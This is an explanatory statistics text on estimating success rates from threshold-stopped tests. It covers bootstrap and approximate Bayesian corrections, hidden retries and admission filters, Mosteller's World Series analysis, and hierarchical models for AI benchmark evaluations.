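Exact probabilities also provide a check on the simulation. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) considers a rule that gives up on a system after an unbroken run of failures. In one setting, the run is 299 attempts, because a system with a 1% success rate would fail that many times in a row less than 5% of the time. A system with a 0.5% success rate would fail 299 times in a row with probability 0.995²⁹⁹, so a correct simulation should give up on it in about 22% of tests.

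### Correcting an estimate by parametric bootstrap

Once there is a real record, simulation can estimate the bias and remove most of it. Statisticians call this method the parametric bootstrap:

1. Calculate the ordinary estimate from the real record.
2. Simulate the test many times, using that estimate as the true p.
3. Calculate the same estimate from each simulated record, and average the results.
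4. Subtract the original estimate from this average to get the estimated bias.
5. Subtract the estimated bias from the original estimate. The corrected value is twice the original estimate minus the simulated average.

The bootstrap estimates the bias by simulation instead of with a formula. For two passes in three attempts, the original estimate is 0.667. When tests that stop at two passes are simulated at that success rate, their average pass rate is 0.751, which is 0.084 too high. Subtracting this bias from the original estimate gives 0.583, the same result as Guo and Liu's shortcut.

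The method cannot correct perfect scores. After 2 of 2, the program simulates a system with p = 1, which never fails, so the simulated average is also 1 and the estimated bias is zero. A result of 0 of 5 has the same problem. In the two-pass test at p = 0.5, 28% of runs end in one of these two results.

Bibbona and Ditlevsen (2010), in *Estimation in discretely observed diffusions killed at a threshold*, tested the bootstrap on a model of a neuron's voltage, where the usable record ends when the voltage reaches a threshold and the neuron fires. They simulated 3,000 recordings and corrected each one with 1,000 further simulations. In one setting, a parameter for the upward drift of the voltage had a true value of 0.43. The ordinary estimates averaged 0.745 and the corrected ones 0.431, while the standard deviation rose only from 0.524 to 0.549. (Part of the original bias came from the shortness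 of the recordings, not from the threshold.)

In a harder setting, with a true value of 2, the correction reduced the average estimate from 4.11 to 2.34 but raised the standard deviation from 3.37 to 3.95. The corrected estimates had a lower combined error across all the parameters in two of the four settings and a higher one in the other two.

*Bias correction and confidence intervals following sequential tests* (Lai, Su and Chuang, 2006) explains that ordinary bootstrap confidence intervals are unreliable after trials with a few interim analyses. The pattern of errors can change sharply with the true value, but the bootstrap simulates trials at only one value.

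### Inferring p by approximate Bayesian computation

The third method simulates many values of p and keeps those that reproduce the real record:

1. Draw a value of p from the prior.
2. Simulate the test at that value, and write down the result in the same form as the real record.
3. Keep the value of p if the simulated record equals the real one, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat until there are several thousand kept values. Their average estimates the posterior mean, and their middle 90% estimates a 90% credible interval.

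*Overview of Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2018) explains why this works. The chance of keeping a value of p is the probability that a test at that p produces the real record, which is the likelihood. Keeping values in proportion to their likelihood has the same effect as multiplying the prior by the likelihood. With a uniform prior and a record of two passes in three attempts, the program keeps one draw in six. The kept values average 0.6, the posterior mean calculated earlier.

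Exact matches become rarer as the number of possible test results grows. *Extending the statistical software package Engine for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) describes the usual remedy, which is to keep a draw if its record is within a chosen distance of the real one. This is why the method is called "approximate" Bayesian computation. If the program accepts only exact matches, the kept values come from the exact posterior, and the only error is noise from their limited number.

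### A thousand tasks with only pass counts

Suppose an evaluator runs the two-pass test on 1,000 tasks, and the system has the same unknown success rate on all of them. The published record gives only the final number of passes on each task, not the number of attempts. The system finished with 0 passes on 78 tasks, 1 on 259 and 2 on 663.

A reader who knows that the test allowed five attempts per task might divide the passes by 5,000. There were 259 + 2 × 663 = 1,585 passes, so this gives 0.317. Matching the counts by simulation gives a different answer. These are the average counts at several values of p:

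| p | No passes | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.317 | 149 | 345 | 506 |
| 0.35 | 116 | 312 | 572 |
| 0.40 | 78 | 259 | 663 |
| 0.45 | 50 | 206 | 744 |
| Published record | 78 | 259 | 663 |

The record matches p = 0.40. At that rate the evaluator would make about 3,963 attempts, and 1,585/3,963 is 0.40. The other 1,037 attempts never took place because the tasks had already reached two passes, but dividing by 5,000 counts them all as failures.

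Dividing the pass count by the allowed attempts gives too low a figure, because tests that reach the threshold early leave the most attempts unused. The usual error is in the other direction. If the record had included the attempts made, averaging the observed pass rates would have overestimated the success rate, at about 0.48. The underestimate is worst for strong systems. A system that never fails would score only 0.4, and one with p = 0.8 would score 0.399.

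Approximate Bayesian computation also gives the uncertainty in the estimate. The program draws p from a uniform prior, simulates 1,000 two-pass tests and keeps the draw if 78 tests end with no passes, 259 with one and 663 with two. The kept draws have a mean of about 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.0083, so a 95% credible interval is about 0.384 to 0.416. Knowing the number of attempts on each task would have reduced the standard deviation only to 0.0078.

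Exact matching is slow here because the program keeps only about 29 draws in a million. If it matches only the number of tasks with two passes (663) and ignores how the other 337 tasks are divided, it keeps about 580 in a million. The standard deviation rises only to 0.0087, because the number of tasks with two passes contains most of the information about p.

A Bayesian analysis of this record has to account for the stopping rule's cap on attempts. The published count of two passes could mean 2 of 2, 2 of 3, 2 of 4 or 2 of 5, and the cap determines which of these results are possible. It doesn't matter whether the evaluator stopped at the second pass, because making all five attempts and recording any score above two as two would give the same probabilities.

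### Checking the method on simulated records

An analyst can test any of these methods on simulated records, where the true success rate p is known. A program draws p from the prior, simulates the test, calculates a 90% interval from the record and checks whether the interval contains p. Over many draws, about 90% of the intervals should contain p. The random error in this percentage is about 1 point with 1,000 draws and 0.3 points with 10,000.

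The standard textbook 90% interval is the observed pass rate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors. For the two-pass test with a uniform prior, it contains p only 47% of the time. Half of the simulated tests end at 2 of 2 or 0 of 5, where the formula gives a standard error of zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. The middle 90% of the posterior contains p 90% of the time, as it should when the simulation draws p from the analyst's prior.

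The check needs to cover many values of p. At p = 0.5, the same posterior intervals contain the true value in 97% of tests. At p = 0.99 they never contain it, because even after 2 passes in 2 attempts the upper end of the interval is only 0.983. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) warns that intervals can look too reliable if the analyst tests them only at a value from the center of the prior.

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) presents a more detailed check for methods that sample from the posterior. The analyst ranks the true p among the sampled values, and over many simulated tests every rank should be equally common. If the true value is too often near the top or the bottom, the posteriors are too narrow. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) describes how to adjust intervals that fail such a check.

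An overall percentage can also hide errors that cancel out, such as intervals that are too wide after poor results and too narrow after good ones. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) therefore distinguishes overall checks from local ones, which assess the intervals for a single record. A local check is easy in a test with only six endings because the analyst can look at each ending separately.

All these checks simulate records from the analyst's prior and stopping rule, so they can reveal a mistake in the calculation but not a wrong prior or stopping rule.

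### A public test of priors

Real or independently chosen data can test the prior itself. *Experiment: Test your priors on Bernoulli processes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a million experiments with five attempts each. Each experiment had a constant success rate, but the rate could differ between experiments, and the author did not disclose how. Readers saw the first four results of every experiment and had to predict how often the fifth would be a pass (an "R" in the post).

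One commenter, Cleo Nardo, made predictions without looking at the data, using a prior that gave extra weight to rates near 0 and 1. The table compares these predictions with those from the uniform prior and with the answers from *Results of “Experiment on Bernoulli processes”*.

| Passes in first four | Uniform prior | Nardo's prior | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 10.6% | 11.0% |
| 1 | 33.3% | 34.8% | 32.5% |
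| 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 65.2% | 67.4% |
| 4 | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.9% |

The uniform prior did slightly better after one or three passes, but it was nearly 6 percentage points off after none or four. These extreme records were the most common and made up about half of the million. An evaluator whose systems tend to be very good or very bad at a task would make the same kind of error with a uniform prior.

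The author had generated 70% of the experiments from a model of a frog hopping left or right along seven lily pads, with random probabilities at each pad. The rest used fair coins, coins with a uniformly random success rate, and similar coins that the author kept only if their first three flips matched. The frog's success rates do not follow a standard distribution, so the author simulated 10 billion experiments to find the correct predictions.

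The experiment was only partly successful as a test of priors, because a million records were enough to calculate the answers almost directly. Several readers did so to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, and the author concluded that 100 records would have been a better test. But the large number of records did make it easy to reject bad priors. One reader's prior predicted about 155,844 experiments with exactly two passes in the first four attempts. The actual number was 161,832, about 16 standard deviations higher.

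### When the simulated test differs from the real one

An analyst who misremembers the stopping rule can get a wrong success rate that still fits the published counts. For the 1,000 tasks, if the analyst thinks the cap was four attempts instead of five, the best match is about p = 0.48. Simulated counts at that rate average 73, 270 and 657, and chance could explain their differences from the published 78, 259 and 663. If the analyst thinks the cap was six, the best match is about p = 0.34, and the fit is again good. The analyst can't tell from the counts alone which cap is right, so they have to ask the evaluator.

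Dependence between attempts may be easier to notice. For example, each attempt after the first might have a 20% chance of repeating the previous result and otherwise be a fresh attempt with p = 0.4. If testing never stopped early, 40% of attempts would still pass, but the average counts would become 128, 249 and 623. A simulation with independent attempts matches these best at p = 0.368, where it produces 101, 294 and 606. The real record has more tasks with no passes and fewer with one than the simulation does, and the difference is too large to be chance. However, tasks of unequal difficulty leave a similar pattern, so the analyst would know that the model was wrong but not why.

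A record of dependent attempts also contains less information than an equally long record of independent ones. *UpSkill* (2026), a paper on training language models to give more varied answers, notes that repeated attempts at the same prompt can be strongly correlated. It suggests dividing the number of attempts k by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two attempts. With ρ = 0.5, five attempts are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same divisor for problems whose success rates vary.

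One remedy is to simulate by resampling whole tasks instead of single attempts. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) tested models on 15 tasks with five attempts at each, then resampled the tasks at random, keeping each task's five results together. Treating all attempts as independent would typically have made the intervals about 1.5 times narrower.

The system may also change during the test, for example if its developer updates it. Suppose p is 0.4 for the first two attempts at every task and 0.6 for the remaining three. The average counts for 1,000 tasks are then 23, 134 and 843. A simulation with a constant success rate of p = 0.526 produces nearly the same counts: 24, 133 and 843. This estimate is wrong for both versions of the system, and the change can't be detected from the fit.

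*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark that gives AI agents eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks, therefore states that its results predict new attempts only if the attempts are independent and the execution configuration stays fixed. An evaluator who records which version of the system made each attempt can also estimate a separate success rate for each version.

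## What can be inferred when part of the record is missing

Evaluators often publish less than they recorded, and these omissions can distort a success rate more than early stopping does. Suppose 10% of people can solve a puzzle, and at most ten people try it. If testing stops at the second solver and the evaluator publishes every result, the observed pass rate averages 13%. If all ten people try, but the evaluator publishes only when at least two succeed, the published rate averages 23%. If testing stops at the second solver and the evaluator publishes only when two people succeed, the published rate averages 35%.

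A reader can allow for an omission by using the probability of the published report, rather than that of the full record, as the likelihood. The report's probability depends on what the evaluator would have published after other results, so the reader needs to know the reporting rule as well as the testing rule.

### A verdict without the attempts

An evaluator might announce that a system reached two passes in the two-pass test without saying how many attempts it took. Subtracting the probabilities of 0 of 5 and 1 of 5 from one gives the likelihood of this verdict:

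1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴ = 1 − (1 − p)⁴(1 + 4p)

If a system passes by succeeding twice in at most five independent attempts, each with success rate p, its chance of passing is 0.08 at p = 0.1, 0.81 at p = 0.5 and more than 0.999 at p = 0.9. When only the verdict is reported, a pass is good evidence against a very low success rate, since it is 10 times as likely at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.1. But it barely separates decent systems from excellent ones, since it is only 1.2 times as likely at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.5. A report of two successes in two attempts would separate them better, since that result is 3.2 times as likely at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.5.

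The verdict would be the same if all five attempts were always run, so the posterior mean can be calculated from the five-attempt totals. Under a uniform prior, every total from 0 to 5 is equally likely, and the passing totals of 2, 3, 4 and 5 give posterior means of 3/7, 4/7, 5/7 and 6/7. A reader who knows only the verdict should therefore use their average, 9/14 or 0.643, compared with 3/4 for a known 2 of 2. The 95% credible interval is 0.19 to 0.98 for the verdict alone and 0.29 to 0.99 for 2 of 2.

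With a cap of ten attempts instead of five, the posterior mean falls to 7/12, or 0.583, because weak systems have more chances to pass twice. Without a cap, every system with p above zero eventually reaches two passes, so the verdict leaves the posterior mean at the prior mean of 0.5. One verdict is weak evidence, but many verdicts on the same system can give a precise estimate, as the capped pass counts from 1,000 tasks did.

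A missing attempt count can also be informative. Suppose the evaluator mentions the number of attempts only after a perfect 2 of 2. A report without that number then means the result was 2 of 3, 2 of 4 or 2 of 5, which lowers the posterior mean from 0.643 to 0.536. A reader who doesn't know the evaluator's habits can't tell which figure to use.

### Hidden retries

Now suppose the evaluator repeats the whole two-pass test, with the same system and the same task, until the system reaches two passes, and publishes only the last test. The reader sees 2 of 2 but not the failed tests before it. Let P be the probability of reaching two passes in one test. The published result could have followed no failed tests, one, two or any other number, so its probability is:

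p² + (1 − P)p² + (1 − P)²p² + … = p²/P

Hidden retries therefore divide the likelihood by the chance of passing. In the two-pass test, that chance is P = p²(1 + 2q + 3q² + 4q³), where q = 1 − p. Dividing p², the likelihood of 2 of 2, by P gives 1/(1 + 2q + 3q² + 4q³). This equals 1 at p = 1 and approaches 1/10 as p approaches zero, so the published 2 of 2 favors a perfect system over one that almost never succeeds by only about 10 to 1. If the evaluator had run just one test, the ratio would grow without limit as p approached zero.

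Ten is the number of different orders of passes and failures in which a test can reach its second pass within five attempts (1 + 2 + 3 + 4). For a very weak system, each order has nearly the same, extremely small probability, and one of the ten is pass-pass.

A system with p = 0.1 would need, on average, about 12 tests and 60 attempts to produce a publishable result. That result would be a perfect score 12% of the time, compared with 1% for any single test. The table shows the posterior means under a uniform prior.

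| Published result | One test only | Unlimited hidden retries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

When retries are hidden, the likelihoods for 2 of 4 and 2 of 5 are highest as the success rate p approaches zero. A strong system would rarely have needed four or five attempts, while a weak one could have been retested until it passed. The verdict alone gives no information about p, because every system that can pass at all will eventually produce a passing test.

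Readers learn much more if the evaluator discloses the failures. If they know that exactly one test fell short before the 2 of 2, the posterior mean is 5/12, or 0.417. If they know only that retries were possible, it is 0.68, which is higher because the system may have succeeded immediately. Knowing the limit on retries also helps. If the evaluator would have retried at most once, the posterior mean is 0.73.

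Mandel and Rinott's *On statistical inference under selection bias* (2007) shows that hidden retries can remove almost all the information from a result. In one version of its example, a scientist gives a drug to 20 patients and consults a statistician only if at most one has an adverse reaction. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval for the reaction rate is 0.025 to 0.975 before any trial. If one patient in 20 reacts in an ordinary trial, the interval becomes 0.012 to 0.238. If the scientist has instead been repeating the trial at the same dose until at most one patient reacted, the same result gives an interval of 0.062 to 0.978. Even a dangerous dose will eventually produce a trial with only one reaction, and it will hardly ever produce one with none, so the statistician should expect to see one reaction in 20 at almost any dose.

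### Admission filters

A benchmark's designers may test each candidate task once and keep it only if enough people solved it, as with the two-solver rule for the ARC puzzles. This hides whole tasks instead of earlier results on the same task. For a filter that requires at least two solvers among ten people, all of whom make an attempt, the arithmetic is:

| People who can solve the task | Chance of admission | Average solve rate if admitted |
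|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 20.3% |
| 10% | 26.4% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 62.4% | 27.7% |
| 50% | 98.9% | 50.4% |

If 10% of people can solve the task, the probability of no solvers is 0.349 and of exactly one is 0.387, leaving 0.264 for two or more. Every admitted task has an observed solve rate of at least 20%, so tasks that 1% and 10% of people can solve look almost the same once admitted.

A filter also changes the mix of tasks. Suppose half of 2,000 candidates are hard tasks that 10% of people can solve, and half are easy tasks that 50% can solve. The filter admits about 264 hard tasks and 989 easy ones. The average true solve rate rises from 30% among the candidates to 41.6% among the admitted tasks. This rise is real, because the admitted tasks are easier on average. Their average observed rate is 44.7%, and the further rise comes from luck in the results that got them admitted. *Bayesian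 Selective Inference* (Rasines and Young, 2020) distinguishes these two kinds of bias.

Suppose two of ten people solved an admitted task, and an analyst wants to know whether it is hard or easy. Among the 2,000 candidates, about 194 hard tasks and 44 easy ones would have exactly two solvers. All 238 pass the filter, so it doesn't change the proportion that are hard. The probability that the task is hard is therefore 194/238, or 82%. An analyst who knows the make-up of the candidate pool and has the full record for this task can ignore the filter.

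But the analyst may never have seen the rejected tasks. Only 21% of the admitted tasks are hard, and using this share as the prior gives a different answer:

| Prior | Likelihood | Chance the task is hard | Estimated solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | Ordinary | 82% | 17% |
| Admitted tasks only | Ordinary | 54% | 28% |
| All candidates | Divided by chance of admission | 94% | 12% |
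| Admitted tasks only | Divided by chance of admission | 82% | 17% |

The second row counts some of the evidence twice. Every task in the benchmark had at least two solvers, which already lowers the share of hard tasks, and the analyst then uses the two solvers again. The third row corrects for a filter that has not affected the prior.

Analysts can often recover the prior for all candidates from the admitted tasks by modeling the filter. Dividing the number of admitted tasks of each kind by that kind's chance of admission gives 264/0.264 and 989/0.989, or 1,000 of each. This method works poorly for tasks that are rarely admitted. Of 1,000 tasks that 1% of people can solve, about four would reach the benchmark, too few to estimate reliably how many the designers rejected. Tasks that nobody can solve are never admitted, so the admitted tasks can't be used to estimate how many there were.

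### Whether a Bayesian should adjust for selection

Philip Dawid's *Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference* (1994) gives the general argument for ignoring such filters. A posterior is already based on all the data, including whatever made an item worth reporting, so "no further adjustment for selection is required" (quoted in Rasines and Young).

Dawid also saw why this might be hard to accept, since Bayesian answers are often nearly the same as frequentist answers that ignore selection, which statisticians agree are wrong. Dawid blamed the prior. In one example, a measurement Y equals an unknown quantity θ plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst estimates θ only if Y is positive. If the prior for θ is a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation λ, the posterior mean is Y × λ²/(1 + λ²). With λ = 1 this is half of Y, but with λ = 10 it is 99% of Y,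 which is almost no correction. A large λ implies that a positive Y probably comes from a large θ and not from a lucky error, even though choosing a large λ looks like an admission of ignorance.

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, tested the argument by simulating the choice of the most active of ten drugs. The true effects came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors had a standard deviation of 2, so the best estimate of a drug's effect is one-fifth of its observed effect. Senn compared 500 drugs chosen at random with 500 that had the best result of their ten. The lines predicting true effects from observed effects had slopes of 0.19 and 0.20. The winners had higher results but needed no extra correction. When the prior is fully known, it already accounts for the range of drugs that might have been tested, so the other nine results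 add no information about the winner's true effect.

The other results do matter if the drugs belong to a class whose average effect is unknown. In another of Senn's examples, with smaller errors, the best drug has an observed effect of 3 and the others average 1. With a fully known prior, the estimate for the best drug is 2, however many others there are. If all drugs in the class have the same effect, the estimate is 1.6 with one other drug and 1.01 with 99 others. Senn (2013) suggests in *Dawid’s Selection Paradox* that Bayesians can use this kind of model to recover part of the frequentist intuition about selection.

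Such a model needs the losers' results. If the report gives only the winner's result, the fact that it won is evidence about the missing results, and so about the whole class. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) defines selection bias as the winner's posterior mean when the analyst ignores the fact that it won, minus its posterior mean when the analyst uses that fact.

*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) provides the most direct evidence on the role of the prior. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 quantities, most of them close to zero, and measured each with an error whose standard deviation was 1. A standard selection procedure selected the 932 whose measurements were more than about 3.1 from zero. With the prior that generated the quantities, 95% credible intervals contained the true value for 95.3% of the selected ones. With a flat prior,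 they contained it for 95.1% of all 100,000 quantities, but for only 65.4% of the selected ones.

Dividing the likelihood by the chance of selection partly corrects this error. For a selected measurement of 3.40, close to the threshold, it lowers the flat-prior estimate from 3.40 to 1.88, while the correct prior gives 1.68. For a measurement of 5.59, well above the threshold, it lowers the estimate only to 5.48, while the correct prior gives 4.59. The adjustment accounts for selection but not for the fact that most of the quantities are near zero.

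Yekutieli also argues that Dawid's conclusion holds only for some kinds of selection. Suppose students' abilities and their test errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and a college admits everyone with a positive score. A professor there should estimate the ability of a student who scored 1 as 0.5. A high-school teacher must estimate every student's ability but may use only positive scores, as if each student retook the test until the score was positive. For a score of 1, the teacher's estimate should be about 0.1. It is lower because the teacher's class still includes all the weak students, each with a positive score, while the college turned most of them away.

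The professor faces an admission filter, while the teacher faces hidden retries. Mandel and Rinott make the same distinction in their drug example. If the scientist tried a new dose each time, with reaction rates drawn independently from the uniform prior, one reaction in 20 gives the ordinary interval of 0.012 to 0.238. A Bayesian can therefore treat the two histories differently, but has to know which one occurred. Frequentists who want reliable intervals among the published results have to adjust in both cases.

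It is not always obvious which history applies. Yekutieli suggests that an adjustment is probably needed for Senn's drugs because they are distinct compounds with fixed effects. For two drugs with observed effects of 0 and 2, the adjustment lowers the winner's estimate from 0.4 to 0.164. That reduction seems too large for an experiment that took place once, since nobody discarded an earlier result in which the other drug won.

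Rasines and Young would adjust to be safe even when the history is unclear. They also doubt that it is enough for intervals to be right on average over the prior. In their example, the prior standard deviation is 1, the error variance is 0.2 and the analyst sees only positive measurements. If the true value is −0.5, about 13% of measurements are positive, and the 90% credible intervals from these contain −0.5 only about 57% of the time. If the analyst saw every measurement, the intervals would contain it 92% of the time. A regulator judging a particular product has good reason to care about this low coverage, even if errors for other products balance it.

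Adjusting has risks even when the prior needs correction. Because the analyst divides by the chance of selection, a value of θ with a tiny chance of selection can have a large adjusted likelihood. Yekutieli shows that if the procedure had selected only measurements above 3.1, and not those below −3.1, the adjusted flat-prior estimate for the measurement of 3.40 would be −2.87, with a 95% interval from −15.41 to 3.91. In the extreme case, where the rule selects only the exact result observed, the adjusted likelihood is the same for every θ, so the data provide no information about θ.

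The two sides also disagree about which prior to use when there is no prior information. Yekutieli would divide the likelihood but keep the usual flat prior, because a decision to publish only some results shouldn't change what the analyst believed beforehand. Rasines and Young reply that a flat prior has its good properties only when the analyst sees every result, and they propose priors calculated from the adjusted likelihood.

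For pass counts, whether to divide the likelihood by the chance of passing usually depends on what the evaluator discarded. If the evaluator discarded earlier tests of the same system on the same task, the reader has to divide. If the evaluator discarded other tasks, the reader should look for information about them, because an accurate prior for all the candidate tasks makes the division unnecessary.

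### Mosteller and the World Series

The World Series, the championship of American baseball, is a test that stops at a threshold. The first team to win four games takes the title, so a Series lasts four to seven games. (Four early Series required five wins.) Frederick Mosteller's *The World Series Competition* (1952) examined how often the better team wins. Chance's *Baseball Playoffs Are a Coin Toss* describes Mosteller's paper as one of the earliest known statistical analyses of baseball.

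The record doesn't show which team was better. Treating the winner of each Series as the better team would exaggerate the better team's strength, since some winners were just lucky. Losing teams won an average of 1.5455 games per Series, so the winners won 4 of every 5.5455 games, or 72%.

Mosteller avoided having to identify the better team. If it wins each game with probability p, and q = 1 − p, the average number of games won by the Series loser is:

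A = 4pq(1 + 2pq + 5p²q²)

This average includes the Series that the better team loses. It is 1.81 when the teams are equal and falls as they become more unequal. The Harvard Crimson's *Yankees Will Win World Series Soon After Middle of Sixth Game* (1957) quotes Mosteller's method, which sets A equal to the observed 1.5455 and solves for p. This gives a p of about 0.65, well below the winners' 72%.

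A team with a 65% chance in each game wins a best-of-seven Series 80% of the time. Mosteller could then estimate how often each league had sent the better team. The American League had won 31 of the 48 Series up to 1951. If it had the better team in a fraction x of them, it should have won 0.80x + 0.20(1 − x) of the titles. Setting this equal to 31/48 gives x = 0.74.

The estimate of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.05 because it rests on only 44 best-of-seven Series. Equal teams would produce an average as low as 1.5455 about one time in 25. *Relative Team Strength in the World Series* (Cassuto and Lowenthal, 2006) used a longer run of data and rejected the hypothesis of equal teams at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. It also found that home advantage could explain the apparent difference in strength.

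The method also assumes that p stays the same throughout a Series and that games are independent. According to Helmbold's RAND Corporation paper, *Have the World Series Been Fixed?*, Mosteller checked for effects of home advantage and of the previous game's result and found no statistical grounds for rejecting these assumptions. Helmbold was looking for signs that someone had been prolonging the Series for profit. By 1969, 22 of the 62 best-of-seven Series had gone to a seventh game, compared with about 14 expected at p = 0.655. Helmbold points out that someone who had bet against a seventh game every year since 1940 would have lost 15 times.

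The excess of seven-game World Series persisted between 1923 and 2018, when 37 of 95 Series, or 39%, went to seven games, according to *Conditional probability and the length of a championship series*. If games are independent and each team's chance of winning stays the same throughout a Series, the probability of a seventh game is at most 31%, reached when the teams are equal. Differences in the teams' strength from year to year would only lower it. Part of the excess comes from the sixth game, which the team trailing three games to two won 65% of the time.

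Mosteller's method gives p of about 0.53 for these 95 Series. Their average length was 5.80 games, almost exactly the 5.81 expected for equal teams, but the model fits badly. Both four-game and seven-game Series were more common than it predicts, and they offset each other in the average.

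## Tasks of unequal difficulty, and predicting further attempts

Mosteller gave every World Series the same p, and most of the calculations above give every task the same success rate. Real benchmarks mix tasks a system almost always solves with ones it almost never solves. When testing stops at a threshold, easy tasks get few attempts and hard ones get many, so the pooled rate no longer equals the average success rate.

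### An easy task and a hard one

Suppose a system has a success rate of 0.8 on one task and 0.2 on another, so its average success rate is 0.5. An evaluator runs the two-pass test on both.

| | Easy task | Hard task | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 (average) |
| Expected attempts | 2.49 | 4.68 | 7.17 |
| Expected passes | 1.99 | 0.94 | 2.93 |
| Average observed pass rate | 0.859 | 0.236 | 0.547 (average) |

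Over many repetitions, the pooled rate approaches 2.93/7.17, or 0.409. This is too low because the hard task receives 65% of the attempts. The average of the observed pass rates is too high, at 0.547, because each rate is biased upward.

Whether the pooled rate or the average of rates is less accurate depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If every task has a success rate of 0.5, the pooled rate is right and the average of rates is 0.092 too high. If half of the tasks always pass and half always fail, each passing task takes two attempts and each failing task takes five. The pooled rate is then 2/7, or 0.286, while the average of rates is 0.5, which is the true mean.

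Averaging the path-count estimates works in all these cases because each estimate is unbiased for its own task. With 500 easy and 500 hard tasks, this average would typically differ from 0.5 by 0.008. But the estimate for an individual task is still unreliable, since a result of 2 of 2 gives an estimate of 100%.

### Modeling the spread of success rates

A hierarchical model treats the tasks' success rates as draws from a common distribution, which the analyst estimates from all the results. The beta distribution is a convenient choice. Its density is proportional to pᵅ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹ and its mean is α/(α + β). When α and β are small, most success rates are near 0 or 1, and as both grow, the rates concentrate around the mean.

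If a task ends with s passes and f failures, the probability of that result, averaged over the possible values of p, is a constant times B(α + s, β + f)/B(α, β), where B is the beta function. The stopping rule affects only the constant. The analyst multiplies these probabilities across tasks and finds the α and β that make the product largest. A fully Bayesian analysis puts priors on α and β instead. If the data leave out tasks that fell short of the threshold, the analyst must also model that exclusion.

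The estimate for each task is then:

(α + s)/(α + β + s + f)

This is an average of the observed pass rate, weighted by the number of attempts, and the mean of the distribution, weighted by α + β. Statisticians call this partial pooling. The more attempts a task has, the more its estimate depends on its own pass rate rather than on the results of other tasks.

For a large benchmark with equal numbers of the easy and hard tasks above, the best fit is about α = 0.92 and β = 0.94. Its mean is 0.496, much closer to the true 0.5 than either the pooled rate or the average of rates.

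| Result | Observed pass rate | Share of such tasks that are easy | Their true average success rate | Beta model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 94% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 80% | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 20% | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 2% | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 0 of 5 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The model greatly improves the estimates for the two most extreme results. It does worse than the observed rate after 2 of 3, 2 of 5 and 1 of 5, because a smooth beta curve can't represent tasks whose success rates are all either 0.2 or 0.8.

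### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package, released by the UK AI Security Institute, for fitting hierarchical models to AI evaluations. Most of the package's models use the log-odds of passing, ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds can take any value, so a model can add up separate effects for the AI system, the subject area and the task.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 0.47 and 0.84. Counting every question equally gives an overall rate of about 0.78, because there are about five times as many reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts the overall rate midway between the two areas' rates. The imbalance comes from the benchmarks' sizes rather than early stopping, but it distorts the total in the same way. The 0.78 figure would still be right for someone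 who wants the chance of passing a random question from this collection.

Luettgau and colleagues recommend the approach for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where the prior matters most. Under the prior in this example, each area's log-odds should be within roughly 0.1 of their common center, or 2 to 3 percentage points when p is near 0.5. The two areas differ by 37 points, and the data from thousands of questions override the prior. With only 20 questions in each area, the same prior would make the two estimates nearly equal.

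Another example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task at each setting. Most tasks had success rates of 0 or 1. A model that gives similar tasks the same success rate can't account for so many extremes, so the institute's researchers gave each task its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution. Pooling the results of a threshold-stopped test distorts the estimate most when half the tasks always pass and half always fail, and benchmarks like this are close to that case.

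A follow-up study, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with three simpler ways of calculating uncertainty. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters of results.

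### The next attempt

The next attempt passes with probability p. Since p is unknown, the predicted chance of a pass is the average of p over the posterior, or the posterior mean. In the beta model, the partial-pooling formula above gives this mean.

After a test reaches its threshold, the pass rate should fall, even if the system doesn't change. In the mix of easy and hard tasks, the tests that reach two passes have an average observed pass rate of 80.5%, but their next attempts pass 67% of the time. The observed rate is higher because the last recorded attempt of a successful test is always a pass, and because some hard tasks reach the threshold by luck. For the same reasons, a quarter of the wild birds that met an 80% criterion in the feeder study could later fall below 80% without having forgotten anything. Tasks that end at 0 of 5 should improve, since their next attempts pass 20% of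 the time.

Predicting several attempts requires more than the posterior mean. With a uniform prior, after 2 passes in 2 attempts, the chance that the next attempt passes is 3/4. If it does, the chance that the following one passes rises to 4/5, so the chance that both pass is 3/4 × 4/5, or 0.6. If the next attempt fails, the chance that the following one also fails is 2/5, so the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 1/4 × 2/5, or 0.9. Treating the two attempts as independent with p = 3/4 would instead give 0.5625 for both passing and 0.9375 for at least one pass.

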